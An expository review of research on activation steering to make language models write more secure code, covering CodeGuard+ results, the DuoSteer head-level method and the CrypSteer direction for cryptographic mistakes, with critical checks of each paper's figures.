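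The main experiments used α = 1, which adds the mean difference at its original length. No probe switches the correction off, and its strength does not decay. Sampling tokens with some randomness (a temperature of 0.4) was also useful, because the researchers found early on that steering can make a model repeat itself.

The paper illustrates the effect with a web application that records stock orders. The model concatenated the stock's name and quantity into an SQL `INSERT` statement when the vector was subtracted, and used placeholders when it was added. Steering also changed the data being inserted, from three values in the first version to four in the second, which adds the word "buy". Neither version names the table's columns, so at most one can work on a given table.

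### Results on CodeGuard+

Wendlinger and colleagues ran each model ten times on CodeGuard+ and counted a program as insecure if either CodeQL or Sonar flagged it. Each table cell gives the percentage with the vector subtracted, then without steering, then with the vector added. The last column uses SVEN's measure, which doesn't require that the program work.

| Model | Working (pass@1) | Working and secure (secure-pass@1) | Secure, SVEN's measure |
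|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 52.2 / 52.9 / 53.1 | 31.6 / 33.0 / 34.9 | 62.6 / 62.6 / 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 76.4 / 75.9 / 78.8 | 50.6 / 49.7 / 52.9 | 65.1 / 65.2 / 66.5 |
| Mistral | 73.0 / 73.2 / 76.5 | 37.1 / 44.2 / 48.7 | 55.6 / 62.5 / 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.6 / 80.3 / 84.4 | 47.3 / 52.8 / 60.3 | 56.4 / 63.8 / 70.7 |
| CodeLlama | 66.2 / 68.1 / 65.7 | 42.9 / 42.1 / 48.2 | 61.3 / 69.2 / 72.0 |
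| StarCoder2 | 75.6 / 73.0 / 72.9 | 42.2 / 45.5 / 46.4 | 55.4 / 61.3 / 64.1 |

In all six models, adding the vector raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure, by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points. StarCoder2's gain of 0.9 points is smaller than the uncertainty in its score either with or without the vector. The paper's intervals cover only repeated runs on the same 91 prompts, so they don't measure how much the results would vary on other tasks.

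The researchers suggest that general-purpose models can improve in both function and security, while coding models tend to lose function as they become more secure. CodeLlama fits this pattern, but DeepSeek-Coder gained more in function than any other model. Llama 3.1's joint score rose by 3.2 points, nearly all of it from writing more programs that work. The share of its working programs that were secure rose only from 61.5% to 61.9%.

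To test whether any disturbance would have done the same, the researchers steered Llama 3.1 with five random vectors of the same length as the security vector. These gave a joint score of 49.0%, compared with 49.7% without steering and 52.9% with the security vector. The improvement therefore depends on the direction, at least in this model.

On Llama 3.1, tripling the steering strength raised SVEN's measure to 67.4% but lowered the joint score to 48.4%, slightly below the unsteered model.

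Steering with one general vector also fails to prevent some weaknesses. When the steered Llama 3.1 wrote ten programs per task, it produced on average eight distinct working programs and nine distinct secure ones on the SQL injection tasks. On tasks that invite log injection (CWE-117), in which an attacker plants false entries in a log file, nearly all the programs worked but none was secure. On the code injection tasks, it produced seven working programs and no secure ones.

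To cover more languages, the researchers used CWEval, whose tasks are in Python, C, C++, Go and JavaScript. CWEval attacks the programs instead of scanning them, so its results don't depend on the patterns that CodeQL and Sonar recognize. The Python vector raised the share of programs that were both working and secure in all four models tested: from 13.6% to 16.8% in Llama 3.1, 16.8% to 20.1% in DeepSeek-Coder, 17.0% to 18.9% in Mistral and 19.0% to 20.1% in CodeLlama. These scores pool the five languages, so they don't show whether each one improved. *Many Repairs, One Direction* re-tested the recipe on cryptographic code in five models. The recipe raised security in all five, though by only 0.3 points in one.

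### Why pushing toward vulnerable code can be easier

In the layer sweep, subtracting the vector changed more of Llama 3.1's answers than adding it did. Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that it is easier to steer a model toward vulnerable code than toward secure code, but they don't test why.

The paper's benchmark results support this only on some measures. Averaged over the six models, subtracting the vector lowered SVEN's measure by 4.7 points, and adding it raised the measure by 2.7. But subtracting the vector raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by 4.0 points, and adding it lowered that share by 2.6. In Llama 3.1, the model used in the sweep, subtracting the vector at normal strength barely changed the security of the code.

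*Many Repairs, One Direction* provides stronger evidence. In all five models, reversing a shared direction for cryptographic code lowered security more than adding it raised security. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work that found a similar asymmetry outside code, with models often moving more easily one way than the other along the same dimension.

Limited room for improvement could explain the layer sweep, but not the cryptographic results. If a model already picks the secure program in 80 of 100 prompts, steering can improve at most 20 answers but can make up to 80 worse. CodeGemma, a Google coding model, wrote secure code 46% of the time without steering, so it had more room to rise than to fall. Yet its rate rose by only 11 points, to 57%, and fell by 17 points, to 29%.

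General damage from steering could also explain why subtracting the vector changes security more than adding it. Suppose a direction shifts security by 5 points either way, but the disturbance lowers it by 2 points in both cases. Adding the vector then raises security by 3 points, and subtracting it lowers security by 7. However, random vectors lowered Llama 3.1's security by less than a point in the SCS-Code experiments. In the cryptographic study, the share of structurally valid programs from Qwen2.5-Coder stayed between 72% and 75% in both directions, yet security rose by only 5 points when the vector was added and fell by 14 when it was subtracted.

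The asymmetry could also come from the model's choices rather than the steering direction. For example, if the secure token leads by 3, 1 and 0.5 in three choices and trails by 2.5 and 3 in two others, a push of 2 toward security changes none of them, but an equal push the other way changes two. A model would behave like this if it mostly chose secure tokens by small margins and insecure ones by large margins, perhaps because it had seen the insecure pattern so often in training. Researchers could check by recording the gap between the two tokens' scores before and after steering. Equal shifts in both directions, with different numbers of changed choices, would support this explanation.

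### Recognizing a flaw and using that knowledge

Models can often identify a vulnerability when asked. In *Broken by Default* (2026), five models reviewed vulnerable code they had written and detected 70 of 89 vulnerabilities, with rates from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large. These figures don't include false alarms. The SCS-Code choice task is also evidence of recognition, though of a limited kind, because the model has two finished programs to compare.

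Having such knowledge doesn't mean a model uses it when writing code. The password example suggests that a related signal is present as a model processes insecure code. The steering results show that the direction can influence what the model writes, and the random-vector control makes it unlikely that this is a side effect of disturbing Llama 3.1. But the researchers produced this influence by intervening, and an unsteered model might represent security along this direction and still choose its tokens for other reasons.

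A more direct test would remove the direction from an unsteered model. If v̂ is the security vector scaled to length one, then

x′ = x − (x · v̂) v̂

deletes whatever part of the activation lies along it. If the model relies on the direction to write secure code, its code should become less secure, and deleting a random direction should have less effect. Subtracting a fixed vector, as Wendlinger and colleagues did, isn't equivalent, since it can push the activations well past neutral to values that the model might never reach by itself.

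Yan and Yao ran a removal test on attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B rather than on a direction. They switched heads off one at a time and measured how far the model's preference for secure code changed. How well a probe could read security from a head was almost unrelated to the effect of switching that head off, with correlations no stronger than 0.072 for any of the five weaknesses. Among the 256 heads that probes read best, the head with the largest effect ranked between 65th and 250th by probe performance, depending on the weakness.

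## Separate directions for security and correctness: DuoSteer

Yan and Yao used their head-removal test to build a steering method, DuoSteer. It adds a security vector at some attention heads and a functional-correctness vector at others. They needed the correctness vector because steering for security alone often broke the programs. On 51 tasks that invite unsafe deserialization, using both vectors cut the share of Llama-3.1-8B's programs that were detectably vulnerable from 65% to 0%. On tasks that invite path traversal, DuoSteer made the results worse overall.

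### Pairs from one model

The vectors and the removal test both use 9,342 contrastive pairs of Python programs that Llama wrote. For each task, it wrote one program from an ordinary prompt and another from a prompt with instructions to include a particular vulnerability.

In 4,260 of the pairs, both programs came from the ordinary prompt. The researchers built the probes and vectors only from these pairs, since a difference between prompts would otherwise end up in the vector. In the other 5,082 pairs, the vulnerable program came from the prompt that asked for a vulnerability. Llama wrote some weaknesses too rarely without being asked, so the researchers added these pairs for the removal test only.

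| Weakness | What goes wrong | Pairs, same prompt | Pairs, different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-22, path traversal | Input selects a file it shouldn't reach | 1,344 | 1,813 |
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | Unescaped input reaches a web page | 1,723 | 2,229 |
| CWE-94, code injection | The program runs input as code | 400 | 467 |
| CWE-295, improper certificate validation | The program doesn't check which server it is talking to | 393 | 251 |
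| CWE-502, unsafe deserialization | Loading stored data can run code hidden in it | 400 | 322 |

On the 274 SecCodePLT test tasks, V is the vulnerability rate according to CodeQL, and C is the share of working programs according to GPT-4.1.

### Switching off one head at a time

In the removal test, called head knockout, the model generates nothing. The experimenter feeds it the ordinary prompt and then a finished secure program, and records the probability that the model gave to each of the program's T tokens. The average log-probability is

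L(secure) = (1/T) Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

Dividing by T keeps a long program from scoring worse merely because it has more tokens. The experimenter scores the vulnerable program in the same way, and the difference is the model's preference:

δ = L(secure) − L(vulnerable)

Next, the experimenter sets the output of head h to zero at every token of the program and repeats both runs, which gives a new preference δₕ. The head's causal effect is the average change over the pairs:

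Δₕ = average of (δₕ − δ)

Suppose the secure program scores −0.50 and the vulnerable one −0.56, so δ = 0.06. With the head off, the scores are −0.58 and −0.57, so δₕ = −0.01 and the change, Δₕ, is −0.07. The vulnerable program now scores slightly higher, which means the head normally promotes secure code. A positive Δₕ would mean it promotes vulnerable code.

Every token counts equally in these averages. If a program of 200 tokens contains one dangerous call, a head that changes the log-probability of that call by 2 changes L by only 0.01. Most pairs differ in much more than one call, so Δₕ also reflects choices about structure and naming. The test also removes only one head at a time, so it can miss heads that perform the same function, since removing either one may have no effect.

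### Why a readable head may not matter

For each weakness, the researchers ranked Llama's 1,024 heads by how well a linear probe could separate secure from vulnerable programs using that head's output. They then knocked out the 256 highest-ranked heads. Probe rank and Δₕ were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.072 and 0.023, none reliably different from zero.

A probe may read information that the model never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a probe may also pick up something that only correlates with the property it is meant to detect. For example, a head that registers whether a program imports `pickle`, Python's module for storing objects, would help a probe for unsafe deserialization even if the head had no influence on whether the model later calls `pickle.loads`.

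The near-zero correlations are a little less conclusive than they look, because they use the sign of Δₕ. If the heads with the most accurate probes all had large effects, but half promoted secure code and half promoted vulnerable code, the correlation would be close to zero even though probe accuracy predicted the size of the effect. The most influential heads provide some evidence against this, since none ranked higher than 65th by probe accuracy. For path traversal, no head's probe reached 65% accuracy, so the ranking may be mostly noise. The test also left out the 768 heads with the lowest probe accuracy, and some of those might have more influence than any head it covered.

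Other studies have found the same gap outside code security. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a probe that predicts from Gemma-2-9B whether a statement is true into SAE latents. Only about 12% of the latents with the most weight in the probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 of the overlapping latents changed 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 latents that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random latents. The 12% overlap is still far above chance, so probe accuracy may be a useful first filter even if it is a poor final criterion.

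*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives another example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Yan and Yao studied. The paper examines how the model handles conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the model's activations raised the paper's main steering score only from 0.132 to 0.156, while another direction raised it to 0.530.

### Steering for security alone

Yan and Yao tried adding the mean-difference vector for security in three places: the whole residual stream at the layer where a probe worked best, the attention heads where probes worked best, and the heads with the strongest knockout effects. The two head versions used between 16 and 128 heads. They tested every version at five strengths. For each weakness, they kept the setting with the best joint score, C(1 − V).

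Each cell below gives V, C and the joint score, in per cent. The last row is a simple average over the five weaknesses.

| | No steering | Whole layer | Heads by probe | Heads by knockout | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-22 | 32.9 / 72.9 / 48.9 | 28.6 / 70.0 / 50.0 | 34.3 / 77.1 / 50.6 | 27.1 / 54.3 / 39.6 | 30.0 / 61.4 / 43.0 |
| CWE-79 | 54.9 / 90.2 / 40.7 | 23.5 / 74.5 / 57.0 | 52.9 / 90.2 / 42.4 | 17.6 / 78.4 / 64.6 | 3.9 / 82.3 / 79.1 |
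| CWE-94 | 51.0 / 25.5 / 12.5 | 51.0 / 25.5 / 12.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 / 14.0 | 33.3 / 9.8 / 6.5 | 37.2 / 27.5 / 17.2 |
| CWE-295 | 5.9 / 41.2 / 38.8 | 2.0 / 56.9 / 55.7 | 9.8 / 55.2 / 49.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 / 56.0 | 7.8 / 60.8 / 56.0 |
| CWE-502 | 64.7 / 58.8 / 20.8 | 39.2 / 70.6 / 42.9 | 23.5 / 70.6 / 54.0 | 19.6 / 54.9 / 44.1 | 0.0 / 94.1 / 94.1 |
| Average | 41.9 / 57.7 / 32.3 | 28.9 / 59.5 / 43.6 | 33.1 / 63.7 / 42.2 | 21.1 / 51.6 / 42.2 | 15.8 / 65.2 / 57.9 |

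Among the single-vector versions, steering the heads with the strongest knockout effects made code most secure, lowering V by an average of 20.8 points. Steering the probe-ranked heads lowered it by 8.8. (The paper's introduction gives a gap of 14.6 points between the two, which is correct only if one leaves out CWE-295. Over all five weaknesses, it is 12.0.)

But steering the knockout-ranked heads also reduced correctness the most. On the code injection tasks, the number of flagged programs fell from 26 to 17 out of 51, while the number that worked fell from 13 to 5. The gain in security and the loss in correctness offset each other in the average joint score, which was 42.2 for both ways of choosing heads. Steering the whole layer, the crudest option, scored slightly better. Finding the influential heads therefore strengthened the effect on security but did not by itself improve the balance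 between security and correctness.

On unsafe deserialization, steering the probe-ranked heads lowered V nearly as much as steering the knockout-ranked ones and left more programs working. This is possible because knockout measures what a head normally contributes, while steering adds something new to the head's output, which later layers may use even if they normally get little from that head.

The researchers suggest that correctness suffers because the security vector disturbs nearby components that help the program work. The cause may also be less specific, since any strong steering can make a program worse.

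### Building the correctness vector

To counteract the damage, the researchers built a vector for correctness from pairs in which both programs were secure but only one worked. Too few of Llama's ordinary programs were suitable, so they steered the model with the security vector alone and kept the programs that CodeQL didn't flag. This gave them about 400 pairs for each weakness. Because CodeQL flags neither program in a pair, subtracting the averages should largely cancel out security.

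These programs come from a model already under security steering, so the vector may partly represent the difference between programs that stayed correct under this steering and programs that it broke. The vector would then be well suited to its purpose, but narrower than a general direction for correct code.

The researchers then ran head knockout again with the new pairs to find the heads that matter most for correctness. During generation, DuoSteer changes the output z of head h at every token:

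z ← z + αₛ (vₛ/σ) [if h is a security head] + α꜀ (v꜀/σ) [if h is a correctness head]

Here vₛ and v꜀ are that head's security and correctness vectors, αₛ and α꜀ are their strengths, and σ contains the standard deviation of each component of the head's output. Take a head that belongs to both sets and has output (1, 0). If vₛ/σ is (0.5, 0), v꜀/σ is (0, 0.2), and the strengths are 3 and 5, the new output is

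(1, 0) + 3 (0.5, 0) + 5 (0, 0.2) = (2.5, 1)

A head in only one set receives only the corresponding vector, and a head in neither keeps its output.

Yan and Yao describe the two sets of heads as largely separate. That is accurate for CWE-295, where 2 of 32 heads belong to both sets, and for CWE-22, where 4 of 32 do, but much less accurate for CWE-502, where 25 of 64 do. DuoSteer worked best on CWE-502, so using two vectors may matter more than placing them at separate heads.

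For comparison, the researchers built a single vector from programs that were both secure and correct and programs that were neither. At its best settings, this vector averaged a joint score of 32.1, about the same as no steering. It had one strength and one set of heads, so it could not steer correctness more strongly than security or steer the two at different heads. The comparison doesn't show which of these restrictions was responsible for the low score. Adding the separate security and correctness vectors at the same heads, or adding the correctness vector alone, would help to answer this, but the paper reports neither experiment. The paper also reports that random vectors and random heads failed to lower V, but gives no figures.

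Other studies give mixed evidence for a correctness direction. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* found one in Qwen2.5-Coder. Adding it raised the pass rate on short Python problems by up to 15.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 11.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and subtracting it lowered the pass rate by up to 12.9% and 11.7%. Tahimic and Cheng steered with an SAE latent for correct code, which fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At those rates, steering every program would help only a model that gets fewer than about 22% of its programs right without steering.

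In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) searched for correctness directions in a model with only three million parameters, which they had trained to solve arithmetic puzzles. By the end of a solution, probes predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. But none of the directions they built consistently improved the model's reasoning, even those optimized to do so. Given this result, DuoSteer's correctness vectors seem more likely to work because each was made for one kind of task than because models have a general correctness direction.

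### Unsafe deserialization in detail

Python programs often save objects in a format called pickle and load them again later:

```python
settings = pickle.loads(data)
settings = json.loads(data)
```

Pickled data can contain instructions that Python carries out while loading, so anyone who can alter the data can run code on the machine. JSON holds only values such as numbers, text and lists. For simple settings, the two lines do the same job, and the fix is to replace the pickle call with the JSON call and save the data as JSON.

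Without steering, CodeQL flagged 64.7% of Llama's programs for these tasks, and 58.8% worked. The joint score was

0.588 × (1 − 0.647) = 0.208

DuoSteer lowered V to zero and raised C to 94.1%:

0.941 × (1 − 0) = 0.941

The product equals the share of programs that are both secure and correct only if the two properties are independent. Of the 51 unsteered programs, 30 worked and 18 passed CodeQL, so between 0 and 18 did both. After steering, all 51 passed CodeQL and 48 worked, so 48 did both, an increase of at least 30 programs.

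GPT-4.1's assessment is probably somewhat generous here, because only 45 of the steered programs passed SecCodePLT's unit tests. That is still well above the 32 that passed without steering. For cross-site scripting, where V dropped nearly as much, the number of programs that passed fell slightly, from 44 to 40.

### The headline average

The paper's abstract reports that DuoSteer reduced V by an average of 26.9 percentage points and raised C by an average of 7.5. The detailed results match the figure for C, but the average reduction in V is 26.1 points. Getting 26.9 requires counting a 1.9-point rise in V on CWE-295 as a fall. This error is small. A bigger problem is that cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialization account for almost 90% of the average reduction, so the average describes none of the five weaknesses well. DuoSteer had a higher joint score than prompting or fine-tuning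 for every weakness.

### Path traversal

On the 70 path traversal tasks, DuoSteer reduced the number of flagged programs from 23 to 21 and working programs from 51 to 43. Security steering at the knockout-ranked heads resulted in four fewer flagged programs than no steering, but broke thirteen. The probe-ranked heads gave the best joint score, 50.6, but with one more flagged program, so the gain came entirely from correctness.

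The difficulty with path traversal seems to lie in the attention heads. A probe on the residual stream could separate secure from vulnerable programs fairly well, as it could for the other weaknesses, but no probe on a single head's output reached 65% accuracy. The information might be spread thinly over many heads, or it might come from the MLP layers, which DuoSteer does not steer. The results of steering the whole layer fit this explanation. There were three fewer flagged programs and two fewer working ones, a far smaller loss than from steering the heads, although differences of two or three programs could easily be chance.

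Path traversal also has no standard repair. One secure program in the researchers' data checks that each member of an archive is a regular file before extracting it. Another loads its templates through a library that stays within one folder. A third stores product reviews in a database instead of in files. An average over such different repairs may not point toward any of them.

### Settings and chance

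The researchers chose each setting in the main results by its score on the test questions, so the results show what DuoSteer can reach rather than what a user should expect. This also favours DuoSteer over its rivals because it has more possible settings. With four head counts and five strengths, a single vector allows 20 combinations. Two vectors with separate strengths allow 100, even if both use the same number of heads, and the best of 100 noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of 20.

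To see how much this mattered, Yan and Yao chose DuoSteer's settings again using 100 held-out pairs for each weakness:

| | No steering | Settings from held-out pairs | Settings from test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-22 | 48.9 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| CWE-79 | 40.7 | 75.9 | 79.1 |
| CWE-94 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 17.2 |
| CWE-295 | 38.8 | 49.8 | 56.0 |
| CWE-502 | 20.8 | 94.1 | 94.1 |

With held-out settings, the two large gains barely change, and the gain on code injection nearly disappears. DuoSteer still averages 55.0, well above the single-vector versions at their most favourable settings. That lead comes only from CWE-79 and CWE-502. For each of the other three weaknesses, at least one single-vector version scored higher.

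The decoding method matters more. In the main results, the model always picked the most probable token, whereas in ordinary use it usually samples with some randomness. When the model sampled at a temperature of 0.7, DuoSteer's joint score on unsafe deserialization fell from 94.1 to 39.6. The unsteered score also fell, to 9.7, so steering still helped a great deal, but the near-perfect result depends on removing the randomness. The result for cross-site scripting held up better, with steering raising the joint score from 26.1 to 74.1 under sampling. For path traversal, steering raised the score by 3.8 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

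Small differences are hard to detect with only 51 to 70 questions per weakness. The researchers resampled the questions 10,000 times to see how often each gain in the joint score would disappear. On Llama, they count three of the five gains as significant. The gains for cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialization are clear. The third, for certificate validation, is significant only in a one-sided test, which doesn't account for the possibility that steering does harm, and its 95% interval runs from −1.9 to 37.1 points. This gain also doesn't come from better security, since the number of flagged programs on those tasks rose from three to four. The evidence that DuoSteer makes Llama's code safer therefore comes mainly from two weaknesses.

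### The same method on Qwen

Yan and Yao repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, with new pairs written by that model:

| | V, no steering → DuoSteer | Joint score, no steering | Joint score, security vector only | Joint score, DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-22 | 28.6% → 25.7% | 52.0 | 53.1 | 58.4 |
| CWE-79 | 27.5% → 2.0% | 62.6 | 82.3 | 82.7 |
| CWE-94 | 23.5% → 11.8% | 22.5 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
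| CWE-295 | 19.6% → 19.6% | 58.3 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| CWE-502 | 35.3% → 11.8% | 29.2 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

All five joint scores rose, which supports the claim that the method works beyond Llama. Only the gain on cross-site scripting is clearly significant, though the gains on code injection and unsafe deserialization come close. V fell by an average of 12.7 points, about half as much as on Llama.

The trade-off that motivated DuoSteer was also milder in Qwen. Applying the security vector alone at the knockout-ranked heads improved the joint score for every weakness, whereas on Llama it worsened the score for two. For cross-site scripting, the security vector alone removed every flagged program, and adding the correctness vector caused one to be flagged again. A correctness vector is probably most useful where security steering does the most damage, which depends on the model.

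### Why some weaknesses respond better

At the security heads, the average cosine between the security and correctness vectors ranges from about −0.20 for path traversal to 0.15 for code injection. As one explanation, the researchers suggest that when the cosine is near zero or negative, the correctness vector adds a small push toward security. But a negative cosine implies the opposite. If the security vector is (1, 0) and the correctness vector is (−0.2, 0.98), adding the correctness vector moves the activation back by 0.2 along the security axis. Later layers might still turn the change into safer code, but the cosine gives no reason to expect it.

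They also suggest that a correctness vector adds little when it overlaps with the security vector. This is sound in principle because, as *VIAS* (2026), a study of steering toward several values at once, points out, two vectors on the same axis can't produce a new direction, whatever their weights. But a cosine of 0.15 is an angle of about 81 degrees, so the vectors hardly overlap.

Their other explanation concerns the repairs in the training pairs, which GPT-4.1 sorted by type. For unsafe deserialization, 71% of the secure programs replaced a dangerous call with a safe one. For cross-site scripting, the most common repair was an added check (44%). For path traversal and certificate validation, where steering did least for security, most pairs showed no single kind of repair. This explanation makes sense, because if most pairs differ in the same way, that difference should dominate the average.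 Code injection fits it less well, since 58% of its repairs were substitutions, yet security steering lowered V by only 17.7 points. The researchers think its substitutions were more varied than those for deserialization.

The paper also reports that weaknesses with more restructured programs among their pairs had larger reductions in V, with a rank correlation of −0.90. It describes this as a correlation with V after steering, but the figure fits the *change* in V. The claim rests on only five weaknesses, and if the two orderings were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would still occur about 8% of the time.

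A simpler measure, the vulnerability rate before steering, orders Llama's results perfectly. The higher a weakness's rate was, the more the security vector at the knockout-ranked heads lowered it. Certificate validation started with only three flagged programs, so there was almost nothing to remove. But the starting rate can't be the whole explanation. On Qwen, path traversal and cross-site scripting started at nearly the same rate, 28.6% and 27.5%, yet security steering removed all 14 cross-site scripting flaws and only 2 of the 20 path traversal flaws.

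## One direction for many cryptographic mistakes: CrypSteer

DuoSteer needs new training pairs, attention heads and strengths for every weakness. In October 2026, researchers at the University of Auckland instead tried CrypSteer, which uses a single vector for ten kinds of cryptographic mistakes in four programming languages. Their paper, *Many Repairs, One Direction*, provides the main evidence on steering against hard-coded keys and passwords. CrypSteer made code safer on average in all five models they tested, but in every model, fewer than half of the steered programs for the password tasks were secure.

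### Why cryptographic code goes wrong

A cryptographic library does the mathematics, but the programmer still chooses the key, the algorithm and several settings. The program runs just as well when those choices are bad. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 for programs that use Java's standard cryptographic library. About 62% of the programs misused it, including all of those for ordinary secret-key encryption. An earlier survey of Java projects on GitHub found misuse in 64% of cases, so GPT-4 may have learned the habits of human programmers.

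Newer models still make these mistakes. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) gave two of them similar tasks without mentioning security. Among the programs that compiled and used the right library, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's and 58.5% of Llama-3.3-70B's contained a misuse.

### Pairs that differ in one choice

The CrypSteer researchers adapted ten mistakes from Mousavi and colleagues' list and defined a secure and an insecure version of each:

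| Mistake | Secure version | Insecure version |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable encryption key | Random key | Fixed text |
| Weak encryption mode | CBC | ECB, which reveals repeated blocks |
| Predictable initialization vector | Random | Constant |
| Short RSA key | 2,048 bits | 1,024 bits |
| Predictable random output | Cryptographic generator | General-purpose generator |
| Predictable salt | Random | Constant |
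| Too few rounds of key derivation | 100,000 | 100 |
| Hard-coded password | Read from the environment | Written in the code |
| Broken hash function | SHA-256 | SHA-1 |
| Weak message authentication | HMAC-SHA-256 | HMAC-MD5 |

An initialization vector makes the same message encrypt differently each time. A salt does a similar job when a program derives a key from a password, and repeating that calculation many times slows down an attacker guessing passwords.

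Five GPT models wrote 12,000 programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python, 300 for each combination of language and mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote every program in a secure and an insecure version. For a predictable key in Python, the insecure version contains these lines:

```python
key = "correct-horse-battery-staple-123".encode("utf-8")
cipher = AESGCM(key)
```

The secure version differs only in where the key comes from:

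```python
key = secrets.token_bytes(32)
cipher = AESGCM(key)
```

Both keys are 32 bytes long and both programs encrypt and decrypt correctly, but anyone who can read the first program's source code has its key.

The researchers made each pair in four forms. The program either stores the value in a named variable or passes it directly to the library, and it either creates the value in place or calls a helper function. This gives 48,000 pairs.

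These pairs are much better controlled than those in earlier studies. Every pair differs by a single focused edit, which was rare in Yan and Yao's pairs. A model also rewrote both halves of each pair, so the difference between them can't simply reflect that one half was edited, a possibility Melo and colleagues could not rule out.

The secure halves still share some patterns. Four of the ten repairs replace a fixed or predictable value with the output of a secure random generator, and two others switch to SHA-256. A direction that fits all ten may therefore partly represent calling a random generator rather than security in general.

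### Repair vectors

To represent a program, the researchers averaged the residual stream over all its tokens, leaving out the import lines at the top. They call the difference between the two halves of a pair a repair vector, since it points from the mistake to the fix. For program i, they averaged over the four forms s:

dᵢ = ¼ Σₛ [x̄ᵢₛ(secure) − x̄ᵢₛ(insecure)]

Here x̄ᵢₛ is the averaged activation. The form of the program made little difference. In Llama, for example, the four vectors from the same TypeScript program with a weak encryption mode had an average cosine similarity of 0.988.

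A repair can affect activations well after the edited line. When the researchers replaced SHA-1 with SHA-256 in a Python program, the activations also changed at a later, unchanged line that prints the length of the result. That change may reflect the printed length, which goes from 20 to 32, rather than security.

CrypSteer uses one layer per model, the one where linear probes best recognized secure programs when tested on languages or mistakes missing from their training data. The probes' AUROC at these layers was between 0.78 and 0.82, compared with at most 0.648 in Melo and colleagues' study of real security fixes. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 14, which is within the range where SCS-Code changed the most answers.

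### The same mistake in different languages

The researchers then averaged the repair vectors for each combination of language and mistake and compared the 40 averages. Vectors for the same mistake pointed in similar directions across languages, while vectors for different mistakes in the same language were closer to right angles:

| Model | Cosine, same mistake in different languages | Cosine, different mistakes in one language | Longest average repair ÷ shortest |
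|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.607 | 0.130 | 19.2 |
| CodeGemma | 0.673 | 0.111 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.673 | 0.095 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.694 | 0.118 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.650 | 0.112 | 16.2 |

In another test, the researchers took the vector for one mistake in one language and looked for the closest match among ten reference vectors built from the other three languages. The closest match was the right mistake in 38 to 40 of 40 cases per model. All six wrong matches involved predictable random output.

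Wendlinger and colleagues had also found that security vectors from different languages resemble each other, but each of their vectors mixed many weaknesses. The cryptographic data show that this similarity also holds for individual mistakes. However, a single vector shared by all the mistakes looks unpromising, because the average cosine between vectors for different mistakes is 0.13, an angle of about 83 degrees. Some mistakes are more closely related, such as broken hash functions and weak message authentication.

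The repairs also differ in length. The longest average repair was 14 to 22 times as long as the shortest, depending on the model. This may be because some repairs change a single number, such as 1024 to 2048, while others replace a whole expression.

### Building the shared direction

These differences in length distort an ordinary mean-difference vector. Suppose one repair is (20, 0) and three others are each (0, 1). Their average is (5, 0.75), which points almost entirely along the first axis, although three of the four repairs point along the second. CrypSteer scales every repair to length one before averaging. The average is then (0.25, 0.75), with each repair weighted equally.

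CrypSteer doesn't stop at this average. If uᵢ is the scaled version of dᵢ, it looks for the unit vector v that maximizes

(1/N) Σᵢ (uᵢ · v)²

where N is 12,000. The solution is the first principal component, the axis along which the repairs extend furthest on average. Each later component maximizes the same quantity at right angles to the earlier ones. Ordinary principal component analysis begins by subtracting the average vector, but CrypSteer skips this step, which would remove much of what the repairs have in common.

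Because the formula squares each term, a repair that points backwards along an axis counts the same as one that points forwards. For example, four repairs might have positions 0.9, 0.9, −0.9 and −0.9 along axis A, and 0.4 each along axis B. The mean square is 0.81 for A and 0.16 for B, so A ranks first. But steering along A would push two of the mistakes the wrong way, while steering along B would help with all four.

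CrypSteer therefore examines the first ten components in both orientations. For each of the 20 candidates, it counts the mistakes whose repairs point in the candidate's direction on average, then picks the candidate with the highest count. It breaks ties by comparing each candidate's worst mistake. It chose the first component in four models and the second in Qwen2.5.

To test whether the direction applies to new programs, the researchers rebuilt it from 70% of the programs and compared it with the repairs in the other 30%. Between 89% and 98% of these repairs pointed at least slightly in that direction, but the average cosine was only 0.32 to 0.34, an angle of about 70 degrees. The shared direction captures a small but consistent part of most repairs.

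The effects of several repairs also roughly add up. For each language, the researchers wrote one program with ten operations that could each be secure or insecure, giving 1,024 combinations. They measured how far each repair alone moved the program along the direction, then added these shifts to predict the positions of the combinations. The median R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.968, but R² was only 0.615 for CodeGemma on TypeScript. Among versions of the same program, position along the direction is therefore close to a weighted count of mistakes.

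### Results at one unit of strength

During generation, CrypSteer changes the activation at the last token of the prompt and at every new token:

x′ = x + ασv

The number σ measures how widely the averaged activations of the 96,000 programs spread around their mean. It ranges from 1.45 in Llama to 17.58 in Qwen2.5-Coder. Using σ makes α = 1 a comparable push in models whose activations differ in scale.

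Each model answered 200 new prompts 30 times, for 6,000 programs per setting. A program counts as secure only if it uses the relevant cryptographic function and every use follows the rules for avoiding the target mistake. An empty program therefore fails, whereas it would pass in studies that only count flagged programs.

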